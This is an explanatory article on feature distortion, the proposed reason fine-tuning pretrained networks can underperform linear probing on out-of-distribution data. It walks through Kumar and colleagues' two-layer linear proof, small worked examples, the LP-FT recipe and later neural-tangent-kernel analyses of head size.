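# Feature Distortion: Why Fine-Tuning Can Lower Accuracy on Out-of-Distribution Data

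## Fine-tuning, linear probing and accuracy on unfamiliar data

Feature distortion is a proposed explanation for a weakness of fine-tuning, the usual way of adapting a trained neural network to a new task. Fine-tuning tends to give high accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training examples, but on data from a different source it can do worse than linear probing, which leaves most of the network unchanged and needs much less computation. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) attributed the loss to a mismatch that develops inside the network during training, and they recommended a change in the order of training that avoids much of it. This matters when labels come from one place and predictions are made for another, as often happens in poverty mapping and medical diagnosis.

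### Pretraining, features and the head

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which combines a list of numbers using adjustable weights and passes the result on. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly measures the error on some examples, works out which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves it slightly. Large networks have millions of weights, and few tasks come with enough labelled examples to set them all well. Engineers therefore often start from a network already trained on a large, general dataset. This earlier training is called pretraining. In *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide for users of the Keras programming library, Chollet (2020) gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise raccoons and so provides a head start on recognising tanukis.

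Functional Map of the World is a dataset for sorting satellite images into 62 categories, such as "hospital" and "impoverished settlement". Kumar and colleagues used about 20,000 labelled images from North America for training and tested the result on images from Africa and Europe. They started with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network for images, which other researchers had pretrained on unlabelled satellite images. Because this kind of pretraining needs no labels, it can use images from any continent.

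All of a network's layers except the last form the feature extractor. In a ResNet-50, they turn an image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, called features. If pretraining has gone well, images with similar content get similar features, whether or not anyone has labelled them. The last layer is the head, which has one weight per feature for each category. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score for the category, and the network predicts the category with the highest score. For a single output, the score is f(x) = vᵀg(x), where x is the input, g(x) the feature vector and v the weights of the head. Because the head is linear, it can weight and add features but cannot make new ones. For 62 categories it has about 127,000 weights, compared with more than 23 million in the feature extractor.

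A new task usually needs a new head, or output layer. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 1,000 outputs for categories such as Yorkshire terriers and acoustic guitars, but none for "impoverished settlement". A network pretrained without labels has no category outputs at all. The standard recipe, described in *Fine-Tuning* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, is to copy everything except the output layer and add a new output layer with random weights and one output per category of the new task. The weights are random because, before training, nobody knows which features go with which category. Some engineers set them to zero instead, which carries no more information. With 62 categories, an untrained head is right about one time in 62, the same as random guessing.

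Vision-language models are an exception. CLIP, for example, was trained on images paired with text and can turn a category's name into a vector comparable with image features. These vectors can serve as a head, called a zero-shot head because it requires no training on the task.

### Two ways to use the labelled images

Linear probing (LP) trains only the head and keeps the feature extractor frozen. This takes little compute, because a program can compute the features of the 20,000 North American images once, store them and fit a simple classifier on top. LP keeps both the strengths and the shortcomings of the pretrained features. If they blur two kinds of building together, no choice of head weights will fully separate them.

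Fine-tuning (FT) trains every layer, starting from a pretrained feature extractor and, usually, a randomly initialized head. Because the features can change, FT can sharpen a distinction that the pretrained features blur. But gradient descent updates the lower layers using an error signal passed back through the head. The head has learned almost nothing in the first steps, so the feature extractor changes to suit a nearly random head.

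A third procedure, LP-FT, trains the head by linear probing and then fine-tunes all layers, starting from that head. Probing takes little computation, so LP-FT takes about as much as fine-tuning alone.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on new inputs from the same source as the training data, here unseen images of North America. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs from a different source, here Africa and Europe. The ID error is the expected loss E[ℓ(f(x), y)] over pairs (x, y) drawn from a distribution P_id, and the OOD error is the same expectation over a different distribution P_ood. The task and the 62 categories are the same in both cases, and only the images differ. "Out-of-distribution" is therefore narrower here than "unfamiliar" in everyday use. It includes an image of a hospital in Kenya but not an image that belongs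 to none of the categories.

### What researchers believed before 2022

The evidence on ID data strongly favoured fine-tuning. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) took 16 image networks pretrained on ImageNet and adapted each to 12 other datasets, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Fine-tuning beat a linear classifier on frozen features in 179 of the 192 pairings. Averaged over the networks, it was significantly better on every dataset except Caltech-101. However, the test images always came from the same dataset as the images used to adapt the network, so the results don't show how either method would perform on data from other distributions.

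Results in language were more mixed. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared frozen features with fine-tuning for two pretrained language models, ELMo and BERT, on seven tasks. With ELMo, frozen features did better on tasks that require comparing two sentences. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 79.6%, against 76.4% for fine-tuning. With BERT the order was nearly the reverse, and fine-tuning scored 6.7 points higher at recognising paraphrases. Peters and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning works better when the pretraining task resembles the new one. They also pointed to the design of ELMo, which reads words one after another and has trouble relating two sentences. The ELMo result is only a loose precedent for linear probing, because the frozen features went into sizeable task-specific networks instead of a linear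 head. The survey *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (2020) explains that fine-tuning is usually more general and convenient because frozen features need a more complex architecture.

Fewer people had looked at what happens to OOD accuracy while fine-tuning is under way. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, did so, using a measure called effective robustness. Across large collections of image classifiers, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy closely, once both are on a logarithmic scale of odds. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

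ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

where acc_in and acc_out are the two accuracies of the model f, and β is the fitted curve. By their fit for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, a model with 75% on the first should get about 63% on the second, and a model with 80% should get about 69%.

Andreassen and colleagues found that the effective robustness of pretrained networks, meaning how far their OOD accuracy exceeds what the curve predicts from ID accuracy, rose to a peak during fine-tuning and then shrank. By the end it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Effective robustness can shrink even while OOD accuracy rises. For example, a hypothetical network might have 75% ID and 66% OOD accuracy halfway through training, and 80% and 69% at the end. If the curve predicts OOD accuracies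 of about 63% and 69% at those points, effective robustness falls from about three points to zero. Kumar and colleagues later described the finding as ID accuracy increasing while OOD accuracy plateaus, but Andreassen and colleagues reported that both kept rising, with OOD accuracy gaining less than the curve would predict.

They also tried to prevent the loss of effective robustness. They suspected that forgetting was a cause, so they mixed pretraining images back into the training of a small network that they were moving from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without these images and only to 63% with them, but its effective robustness did not improve at all.

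They also found that the rise and fall of effective robustness did not depend on whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer, which is hard to reconcile with explanations that blame changes in the features. But much of their evidence comes from ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, test sets that closely resemble the original data, and Kumar and colleagues expect linear probing to help only when the new data differ much more.

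Practitioners were already in the habit of training the new layers first. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained a robot to use camera images for tasks such as hanging up a coat hanger and screwing on a bottle cap. They had pretrained the vision layers to locate objects, but the layers that control the motors started untrained. So they first trained the motor layers alone, which was quick because those layers were small, and then trained the entire network. They found that otherwise the large error signal from the untrained layers made the vision layers forget useful features.

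General teaching material gave the same advice for much the same reason. An R edition of the Keras guide *transfer learning*, on the University of Bristol's website, warns that random layers cause very large updates, which "will destroy your pre-trained features". The fastai library built the schedule into a single command. Its code, as copied by a user into the forum thread *"fine_tune" vs. "fit_one_cycle"*, by default trains the new head for one pass over the data, then halves the base learning rate (the size of the training steps) and trains all the layers. None of these sources presented the schedule as a way to raise OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues, who credit both Levine's group and fastai, knew of no earlier work that had used it for that.

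### The feature distortion claim and its three parts

Kumar and colleagues' claim applies when the pretrained features are good and the new data differ a lot from the training data. Fine-tuning begins with a random head, which must change a great deal to fit the North American images. As the head changes, so do the features of images like those in the training set, while features in other directions stay largely as pretraining left them. The head ends up suited to the changed features. Images from Africa still have features close to the pretrained ones, so the head misclassifies them. If fine-tuning instead starts from a head that already fits the pretrained features, little error remains to correct, so the features change far less and OOD accuracy holds up.

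Distortion here means that fine-tuning changes the features of some images more than others. If training rotated or rescaled the features of every image in the same way, a matching change to the head would cancel the effect. Suppose that pretraining has placed images of hospitals in Ohio and Kenya close together in feature space. Fine-tuning on the Ohio images moves their features, and the head is trained to recognize hospitals at the new location. The features of the Kenya images have not moved with them, so the head may misclassify those images.

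This account joins three statements that could be true or false separately.

In the original experiments, fine-tuning was on average 7 percentage points less accurate than linear probing on out-of-distribution data and 2 points more accurate on in-distribution data, over ten test sets. It still did far better than training from scratch. Feature distortion is only one possible explanation for these results. A network fine-tuned on North American images might also fail on African ones because it has come to rely on a cue that accompanies hospitals only in North America.

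**The loss of OOD accuracy comes from features changing unevenly.** Support for this has to come from mathematics or from measurements inside the network. Kumar and colleagues proved a version of it for a simplified network with two linear layers, and in real networks they measured how far the features of ID and OOD images moved during training. ID features moved further in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was fine-tuning on the satellite images, the example that makes the idea easiest to picture, where OOD features moved further.

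**A better starting head prevents the loss.** Success for LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) would support this claim directly. It would give weaker support to the uneven-change explanation, because the older explanation for training the head first also predicts a benefit. On that explanation, a random head sends large, destructive updates into the lower layers, so the amount of feature change matters and its evenness does not. Failure of LP-FT would not be conclusive either, because linear probing sees only the North American labels, and the head it finds may fit those images well but work poorly for Africa.

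## The proof in a two-layer linear network

The claim that features change unevenly is hard to prove for a real network, because no formula describes the path that gradient descent takes through millions of weights. The path matters because fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss on the same data and differ only in where they start. Kumar and colleagues therefore studied a network with two linear layers. The path has no general formula there either, but certain quantities stay constant along it. They used these quantities to prove that, if the pretrained features are good enough, fine-tuning from a random head has some OOD error at every moment of training.

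### The model

The feature extractor in this network is a single matrix B with k rows and d columns. It turns an input x, a vector of d numbers, into k features Bx, and the head v combines these into one number:

f(x) = vᵀBx.

The task is regression, so the target y is also a number, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. With the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their targets in a vector Y, the training loss is

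L̂(v, B) = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖².

A network of this form can, by assumption, give the right answer to everything: y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, without noise, for ID and OOD inputs alike. Here B⋆ holds the ideal features, v⋆ is the best head for them, and w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ lists the weight that the truth puts on each input number. Pretraining supplies only an approximation, B₀. Within each of these two matrices the rows have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The feature error ε measures how far apart the matrices are:

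ε = min over rotations U of ‖B₀ − UB⋆‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is the most by which a matrix can lengthen a unit vector. The minimum over rotations is there because a head can undo any rotation of the features.

The training inputs span an m-dimensional subspace S, the ID subspace, and m must be smaller than d − k. Kumar and colleagues suggest thinking of about 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 training directions and 100 features. Because the training data leave so many directions uncovered, infinitely many choices of v and B fit the data exactly but give different predictions for inputs outside S. OOD inputs have components outside S, since the matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] over OOD inputs must be invertible, which means that these inputs together span all d dimensions.

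Both training methods follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and start from the features B₀ and a head v₀ that is random or zero. Linear probing updates only v, while fine-tuning updates v and B together.

### Why some features never move

Let r = XBᵀv − Y be the vector of errors on the training data. Differentiating the loss with respect to B gives

∇_B L̂ = 2v rᵀX.

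For a single training input x, the gradient with respect to B is 2r·vxᵀ, where r is a number. Each step of fine-tuning therefore only adds a multiple of x to each row of B. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, so ∇_B L̂ u = 0, and the features Bu stay at their pretrained value B₀u throughout fine-tuning. This part of the argument doesn't depend on infinitely small steps, since a gradient step of any size has the same form. Inside the ID subspace, the gradient is generally not zero, so the features there change.

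This is an exact case of feature distortion. The output for an input u perpendicular to the training data can still change, because it equals vᵀB₀u and training changes the head v, which all inputs share. The network then combines u's old features with a head fitted to the changed features of the ID inputs.

### An example in two dimensions

In a small example, each input has two coordinates and the network has one feature. The pretrained features B₀ = (0.6, 0.8) are already correct and the true head is 1, so the correct output for an input (x₁, x₂) is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The head starts at 0, and the only training input is (1, 0), with target 0.6, so the ID subspace is the horizontal axis. The test input is (0, 1), on the vertical axis, where the correct output is 0.8.

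Linear probing has to solve 0.6v = 0.6. It arrives at v = 1 and predicts 0.8, which is correct.

In fine-tuning, write B = (b₁, b₂). The vertical component b₂ stays at 0.8, as it must. The other two numbers follow

dv/dt = −2b₁(vb₁ − 0.6) and db₁/dt = −2v(vb₁ − 0.6).

Multiplying the equation for v by v and the equation for b₁ by b₁ makes their right-hand sides identical. So v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, and v² − b₁² stays at its starting value, 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. Training stops when the network fits its one example, which happens when vb₁ = 0.6. The only positive numbers that satisfy both conditions are b₁ ≈ 0.898 and v ≈ 0.668. The prediction on the vertical axis is then 0.668 × 0.8 ≈ 0.535, a third too low.

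The product vb₁ had to rise from 0 to 0.6, and gradient flow increased both factors. On the horizontal axis, a larger feature makes up for a head that is too small, but on the vertical axis the feature is still 0.8, so the prediction is correct only if the head is 1.

In this example, LP-FT starts fine-tuning from the probed head, v = 1, where the training error is already zero. Both gradients are therefore zero, so the weights don't change and the prediction stays at 0.8.

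Stopping early would not help plain fine-tuning, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.668, so the vertical prediction climbs from 0 to 0.535 and is closest to the truth at the end. Using a different training target to push the head higher along the same curve would not help either, because every point on the curve is wrong on at least one axis. The vertical prediction is correct only when the head is 1. Since b₁² = v² + 0.36, b₁ is then about 1.166, and the network would predict 1.166 on the horizontal axis instead of 0.6.

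### What happens when the features are imperfect

Real pretrained features have errors, which can make the loss from fine-tuning larger or smaller. The table keeps the truth, (0.6, 0.8), and the training example the same but varies the starting features. The right prediction on the vertical axis is 0.8 in every row.

| Pretrained features | Feature error ε | Linear probing predicts | Fine-tuning predicts |
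|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.800 | 0.535 |
| (0.7, 0.714) | 0.13 | 0.612 | 0.453 |
| (0.5, 0.866) | 0.12 | 1.039 | 0.605 |
| (0.1, 0.995) | 0.54 | 5.97 | 0.768 |

Features of (0.7, 0.714) give the vertical axis too little weight. Probing needs a head of only 0.857 to fit the training example, and its vertical prediction is too low. Fine-tuning starts from the same features and predicts even less, so probing is closer. Features of (0.5, 0.866) give the vertical axis too much weight. Probing needs a head of 1.2 to fit the training example, and its vertical prediction is too high. Fine-tuning ends with a smaller head and still predicts too little, but the extra vertical weight makes up part of the shortfall. It misses by 0.195, compared with 0.239 for probing and 0.265 for fine-tuning from perfect features.

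The cancellation can even be complete. If fine-tuning starts from the features (0.5, 0.866) with a head of about 0.826 instead of 0, it ends at the right answer on both axes, although neither the features nor the head was right to begin with. A general lower bound on the error of fine-tuning therefore has to allow for the possibility that feature error reduces that error, and the paper's bound does so by subtracting ε. Kumar and colleagues would have preferred a bound that rises as the features get worse. They think such cancellation is "very unlikely" and hope that later work will find a way to use this. Exact cancellation is indeed a coincidence, but in this example partial cancellation happens whenever the features lean too far towards the vertical axis.

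In the last row, the features barely respond to the training direction. Probing then needs a head of 6 to fit a single example, and that head also multiplies the features of every other input by 6. Probing's advantage depends on the training data activating the features that matter.

### Theorem 3.3

The general result concerns the network (v_t, B_t) that fine-tuning has reached at time t. Write R₀ for the space that the rows of B₀ span, and S⊥ for all the directions perpendicular to the training data. Then, for every t,

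√L_ood(v_t, B_t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · ( C · [cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k] · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ).

Each part of the formula has a counterpart in the example:

- σ_min(Σ) is the smallest amount by which OOD inputs vary in any direction. It turns an error in the network's weights into an expected error on OOD data.
- cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) measures how much of the pretrained features lies outside the training data. It is the length that remains of a unit vector in R₀ after projection onto S⊥, for whichever unit vector keeps the least. In the example R₀ is the line through (0.6, 0.8) and the value is 0.8. It must be positive for the theorem to apply.
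- φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²| is the head alignment error. For a head that starts at zero it equals ‖v⋆‖⁴, which is 1 in the example.
- k is the number of features, and ‖w⋆‖ is the length of the true weight vector.
- C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem.

Kumar and colleagues state the theorem without C, but their proof drops constant factors, and the bound can fail without it. In the example, the formula without C gives 0.8/4 = 0.2, which is below the true error of 0.265. But if perfect features are (0.9, 0.436) and the head again starts at zero, it gives 0.109, which is above fine-tuning's true error of 0.103. (The theorem requires m < d − k, which is impossible with two input dimensions. Adding a third dimension to which both the features and the truth give no weight satisfies the condition and changes none of these figures.) The theorem is numbered 3.2 in the ICLR 2022 version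 of the paper, where the other main results below are also numbered one lower.

A random head rarely avoids the bound. If its weights are normally distributed, with any variance, φ² is at least a constant times δ‖v⋆‖⁴ with probability 1 − δ. The random weights contain no information about the direction of v⋆, so the head seldom has the right component along it.

### Why the bound holds at every moment

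The proof generalises the constant v² − b₁² from the example. Under gradient flow the head and the features change according to

dv/dt = −2BXᵀr and dB/dt = −2v rᵀX.

These imply that vvᵀ and BBᵀ both change at the rate −2(BXᵀrvᵀ + vrᵀXBᵀ), so the k × k matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its starting value throughout training. The head therefore cannot grow unless the features grow with it. Kumar and colleagues took this "balancedness" property from earlier work on linear networks.

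They then show that if the network is nearly right everywhere at some time t, meaning that its overall weights B_tᵀv_t lie within a small distance Δ of w⋆, the starting head must already have been well aligned. If it was not, the network never gets that close to w⋆.

Begin with the inputs outside the training data. Write c for cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥). Because c is positive, every direction in the k-dimensional feature space is within reach of some input that is perpendicular to the training data. More precisely, an input of length at most one produces pretrained features of length c in that direction. The features of such inputs have not moved, and they are within ε of ideal. If the network is nearly right on all of them, then its head must weight every feature nearly as v⋆ does:

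‖v_t − v⋆‖ ≤ (Δ + ε‖v⋆‖) / c.

In the example, this is the step that says a correct vertical prediction takes a head of 1.

In the training directions, the network's weights B_tᵀv_t are close to w⋆, which is close to B₀ᵀv⋆, and the head v_t is close to v⋆. So B_tᵀv⋆ is close to B₀ᵀv⋆, which means the combination of features that the best head uses can hardly have changed. Making "close" precise requires a limit on the size of B_t. Adding up the diagonal entries of the constant matrix gives this limit, because it shows that the sum of the squared entries of B_t equals k + ‖v_t‖² − ‖v₀‖². The printed proof has v⋆ instead of v_t in this formula, but the slip does little harm because the previous step shows that the two are close.

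The last step combines the two. Multiplying the constant matrix by v⋆ from both sides gives

(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − ‖B₀ᵀv⋆‖² = (v_tᵀv⋆)² − ‖B_tᵀv⋆‖².

The two terms with B nearly cancel, and v_t is close to v⋆, so (v₀ᵀv⋆)² is close to (v⋆ᵀv⋆)², which means φ² is small. So if φ² is large compared with ε, Δ cannot be small. Tracking the errors through these steps gives the powers of ‖w⋆‖, k and c in the theorem.

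To fit the unchanged features, the head would have to grow so much that the features in the ID subspace grew too, and the network would then be wrong in that subspace. If the head instead fits the changed ID features, it is wrong for the unchanged ones. At every time t, the network therefore has error in the ID subspace, in its complement or in both, so early stopping cannot help in this model, even if OOD data is used to choose when to stop. Kumar and colleagues later checked the same prediction on real networks.

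The argument depends on gradient flow. With ordinary step sizes, vvᵀ − BBᵀ drifts a little at each step, so the result is exact only in the limit of zero step size and approximate for small learning rates.

### Comparing the two methods

Theorem 3.3 covers only fine-tuning. To show that linear probing does better, Kumar and colleagues also need an upper bound on its error. For this they assume that all ID inputs, not only those in the training set, lie in the subspace S, that there are at least m training examples, and that k < m < d − k.

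Under these assumptions the OOD error of probing, measured as a root, is at most proportional to

ε‖w⋆‖ / cos²θ_max(R₀, S).

This goes to zero as the features approach the ideal. The denominator measures how well the training data cover the features. It accounts for the last row of the table, where the cosine is 0.1 and its square is 0.01.

Theorem 3.5 puts the two halves together. Let the pretrained features B₀ approach B⋆ while everything else stays fixed, and assume that the ideal features are neither partly invisible in S nor partly invisible in S⊥ (the cosines of their largest angles to both spaces must be positive). Then the ratio

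L_ood of linear probing / smallest L_ood of fine-tuning at any time

goes to zero in probability. The numerator vanishes with ε. The denominator stays above a positive number, because even perfect features don't correct a random head. So probing does not merely come out ahead for good enough features, it comes out ahead by any factor one cares to name.

The condition on the angles requires the cosine of the largest angle between the ideal features and S to be positive. This is mild if S is a random subspace, since it then holds with probability one. Kumar and colleagues put the cosine in that case at roughly (√m − √k)/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 0.61 with their illustrative dimensions. But the condition excludes an important case, because it fails unless the training data vary along every ideal feature separately. If two features always move together in the training set,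 the cosine is zero, and a linear probe cannot determine which of them the target follows. Real training sets come close to this whenever a convenient cue accompanies the right one.

How good do the features have to be? Theorem 3.5 concerns a limit and gives no number. Theorem A.15 does, for ID inputs that follow a normal distribution within S, at least 5m training examples, and a true weight vector of fixed length. With probability at least 1 − δ, probing has lower OOD error than fine-tuning at every time t, provided that

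ε < C · cos θ_max(R⋆, S⊥) · cos²θ_max(R⋆, S) · δ² / (√k · log(n/δ)),

where R⋆ is the space that the rows of B⋆ span and C is again an unspecified constant. More features, or training data that cover the useful features poorly, make the requirement stricter.

The condition can be very strict. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, 20,000 training examples and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.00002 times C, even with both cosines at their largest possible value of 1. The feature error can be as large as 2. This calculation doesn't give a practical threshold without the value of C, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary, since probing can win with much worse features, as it did with (0.7, 0.714). But the theorem does not show that the features of any actual pretrained network are good enough.

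Proposition 3.6 shows that fine-tuning can have lower ID error than probing when there are more training directions than features. This happens with probability one if w⋆ is not exactly a combination of the pretrained features, a condition on angles like the previous ones holds, and fine-tuning converges to a local minimum. The two-dimensional example cannot show this advantage because, with one feature and one training direction, both methods fit the training data perfectly.

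In a two-layer linear network, every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum, and the network with B⋆ and v⋆ has zero training loss. Fine-tuning therefore fits every training example. Because the examples span S and the model is linear, the fine-tuned model is also correct on all of S, so its ID error is zero. Probing has only k weights to fit m independent directions, so when the features are slightly wrong, it cannot remove all of the error.

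A slightly larger example shows both sides of the trade-off. Inputs have three coordinates, the true weights are (0.6, 0.4, 0.693), and the pretrained features are (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), which is still one feature. Training uses the first two axes and testing uses the third. (As before, adding an unused coordinate meets the formal conditions.) Probing learns a head of 1. It predicts 0.5 on both training axes, where the targets are 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.707 on the third, an error of 0.014. Fine-tuning from a zero head fits both training axes exactly but predicts 0.507 on the third, an error of 0.186.

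Labels in this model contain no noise, so the ID comparison does not show the effects of overfitting. In slides on the work, Kumar and colleagues point out that Theorem 3.3 applies whenever test inputs have components outside the span of the training examples, which also happens in ordinary ID testing when there are very few examples. Kornblith's group had reported that probing can be more accurate with so few examples, and that fine-tuning overtook it once there were more than about 30 per class.

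### Linear probing first

The head alignment error φ² is the only quantity in Theorem 3.3 that someone can easily change when fine-tuning a given model on given data. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the probed head.

Proposition 3.7 formally supports this. It assumes perfect pretrained features, up to a rotation, and the same conditions on angles. Under these assumptions, at all times during fine-tuning, OOD error is positive when starting from a random head and zero with LP-FT. The proof for LP-FT uses the same argument as the two-dimensional example. With perfect features, linear probing finds the perfect head, so the training errors and the gradients for both layers are zero, and fine-tuning doesn't change the weights.

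The proposition covers only the case of perfect features, where probing alone already has zero error, both ID and OOD, and the second stage of LP-FT does nothing. It confirms that a good starting head prevents distortion. But the reason to use LP-FT is that it should improve imperfect features, and no theorem in the paper covers that. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the proposition a first-cut result and describing the analysis of LP-FT in the slides as "very toy".

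The three-axis example behaves as hoped. LP-FT starts from the probed head of 1, fits both training axes exactly, and ends with a head of 1.007. It predicts 0.712 on the third axis, an error of 0.019. That is close to probing's error of 0.014 and a tenth of the error of fine-tuning from zero. But one favourable example does not prove a bound, and other examples give different results. With the features (0.1, 0.995) from the table, the probed head of 6 leaves no training error, so LP-FT keeps it and predicts 5.97 on the vertical axis, where the truth is 0.8 and plain fine-tuning predicts 0.768.

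Theorem 3.3 cannot fill the gap because it is a lower bound: it shows that a badly aligned head leads to error, not that a well-aligned head avoids it. The measure φ² can also be zero for a head that leads to error. Suppose the two-dimensional example starts with perfect features and a head of −1, the exact opposite of the right one. φ² is zero because squaring removes the sign. Gradient flow then moves b₁ through zero to −0.6, which fits the training example with the head still at −1, and the prediction on the vertical axis is −0.8 instead of 0.8. An upper bound would need an argument that follows the weights, and Kumar and colleagues report that they could not find one, because with imperfect features the equations have no closed-form solution except in very special cases.

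### How far the argument reaches

The theorem guarantees that fine-tuning has some error, but only a small amount. With 2,048 features and ‖w⋆‖ = 1, the factors √k and (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² alone divide the bound by about 180. The theorem therefore shows that distortion can cause error in principle, but it can't be used to estimate how many points of accuracy a real network should lose.

The theorem bounds the average error over an OOD distribution that varies in every direction, so the fine-tuned network may still be accurate in some directions. With perfect features, its error on an input u outside the training span is (v_t − v⋆)ᵀB₀u, which is zero whenever the features of u are perpendicular to the gap between the two heads. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle between R₀ and S⊥ could replace the largest in the theorem, and they write that fine-tuning would then have error in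 every direction outside the training span. The stronger bound may well be true, but that description of it cannot be literally right. A linear model's error is a linear function of the input, so if there are two independent directions outside the training span, some nonzero combination of them has no error.

The division of inputs into trained and untrained directions is also a property of linear models. In a linear extractor, an update for one image changes another image's features only to the extent that the two images overlap as vectors. Photographs of different hospitals overlap a good deal, even across continents. In a deep network, a change to an early layer alters the features of practically every image.

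Taken literally, the theorem would not apply to one of the original experiments, because the training data would leave few or no directions outside the ID subspace. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, and the training set has more than a million pictures, enough to span all or nearly all of the input space. Kumar and colleagues suggest addressing this with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as linear in its weights. The number of weights then replaces the input dimension, and it is usually far larger than the number of training directions. They did not carry out this analysis, and they also left open what happens with classification losses, explicit regularisation and different learning rates for different layers. Other researchers have since analysed kernel approximations and networks with nonlinear layers.

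## Later theory: head size, nonlinear networks and learning new features

The proof for linear networks used squared error, and it covered the second stage of LP-FT only when the pretrained features were perfect and that stage had nothing left to improve. Later theorists studied classification, nonlinear layers and tasks that need a feature the pretrained network lacks. Their work supports the claim that the starting head controls how features change early in fine-tuning, but casts doubt on whether a probed head is enough to preserve those features.

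### Training as a linear approximation

Kumar and colleagues had suggested using the neural tangent kernel to extend their proof to deep networks. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used it to analyse LP-FT for classification.

The approximation replaces the network's output f(x) with its first-order expansion around the starting weights. If the weights θ change by a small amount Δθ, the output changes by about (∂f(x)/∂θ)Δθ. Gradient descent on a training example xᵢ moves the weights along that example's own derivatives, multiplied by its error δᵢ. The output for another input x therefore changes by

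η Θ(x, xᵢ) δᵢ, where Θ(x, xᵢ) = (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ)ᵀ

and η is the learning rate. The kernel Θ measures how far learning on xᵢ carries over to x. The error δᵢ has one number per class: 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, minus the predicted probabilities. The approximation keeps Θ at its starting value throughout, so it is accurate only while the weights stay close to where they began.

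Write the output as f(x) = Vg(x) + b, where the head V has one row of weights per class, g(x) is the feature vector and b is a constant for each class. Because each weight belongs either to the head or to the feature extractor, the kernel splits into a sum:

Θ(x, xᵢ) = (g(x)·g(xᵢ) + 1) I + V K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and K is the kernel of the feature extractor alone, with derivatives of g in place of derivatives of f. The term with I comes from training the head, so linear probing has it too. The term with K comes from training the layers below and exists only in fine-tuning. If fine-tuning amounts to one pass over the training examples, it changes the features of x by

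η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ δᵢ.

This formula reproduces the frozen directions of the linear proof. When g(x) = Bx, K(x, xᵢ) is the identity matrix times the inner product of x and xᵢ. If x is perpendicular to every training input, K is zero for all of them and the features of x don't change. In a deep network K is rarely zero, so the features of an unfamiliar image move by an amount that depends on the values of K between that image and the training images. Tomihari and Sato did not derive a bound on OOD error from this formula, so their result supports the original account of how features move but not its account of how much that movement lowers accuracy.

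### Why a larger head can protect the features

Probing makes the errors δᵢ smaller, because the probed head already classifies many training examples correctly. This is the original explanation of LP-FT, applied to classification. The new part of the analysis is that probing also makes the head V larger. V appears once in the formula for the features but twice in the term through which the lower layers change the output, so when V is large, a small change in the features is enough to change the output a lot.

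In a network with a single feature of value 1, a training input of length 1 and a head v, an error δ changes the head by ηδ and the feature by ηvδ. To first order, the score then changes by η(1 + v²)δ. Raising the score by 1 therefore moves the feature by v/(1 + v²), which is 0.5 for a head of 1, 0.19 for a head of 5 and 0.04 for a head of 25.

The comparison assumes that training stops at the same change in score. If the learning rate, number of steps and errors are held fixed instead, the formula gives the opposite result, because the features then move in proportion to V. Tomihari and Sato add that people usually fine-tune with a smaller learning rate after probing, and they present the whole explanation as a hypothesis. Their measurements on a language model are consistent with it. On one dataset, probing raised the norm of the head (the square root of the sum of its squared weights)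 from 0.95 to 24.8, while plain fine-tuning left it at 0.96. When they rescaled the head by hand before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always went with smaller feature changes.

The head grows because of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. Once the network classifies an example correctly, scaling up the head moves that probability closer to 1 and lowers the loss. In fine-tuning, changes to the lower layers can also lower the loss, so less of the reduction has to come from a larger head. Tomihari and Sato add that a probe can seldom classify every training example correctly, so training keeps pushing the head to grow. This inference is doubtful, because if no head can classify every example correctly, the loss on the misclassified ones rises as the head grows, and the total loss generally reaches its minimum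 at a finite head size. The probes in their experiments also included a penalty on large weights, so the size of the head depends on that penalty as well as on the data.

Squared error does not cause this growth. In the regression model of Kumar and colleagues, the best head has a definite length, so a head that is too long counts as badly aligned under the head alignment error φ². In classification, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change the top choice, so a head 25 times longer can be as accurate. According to the kernel account, the longer head is even the better starting point. Head size is therefore a second reason LP-FT works, and the original theory could not have included it.

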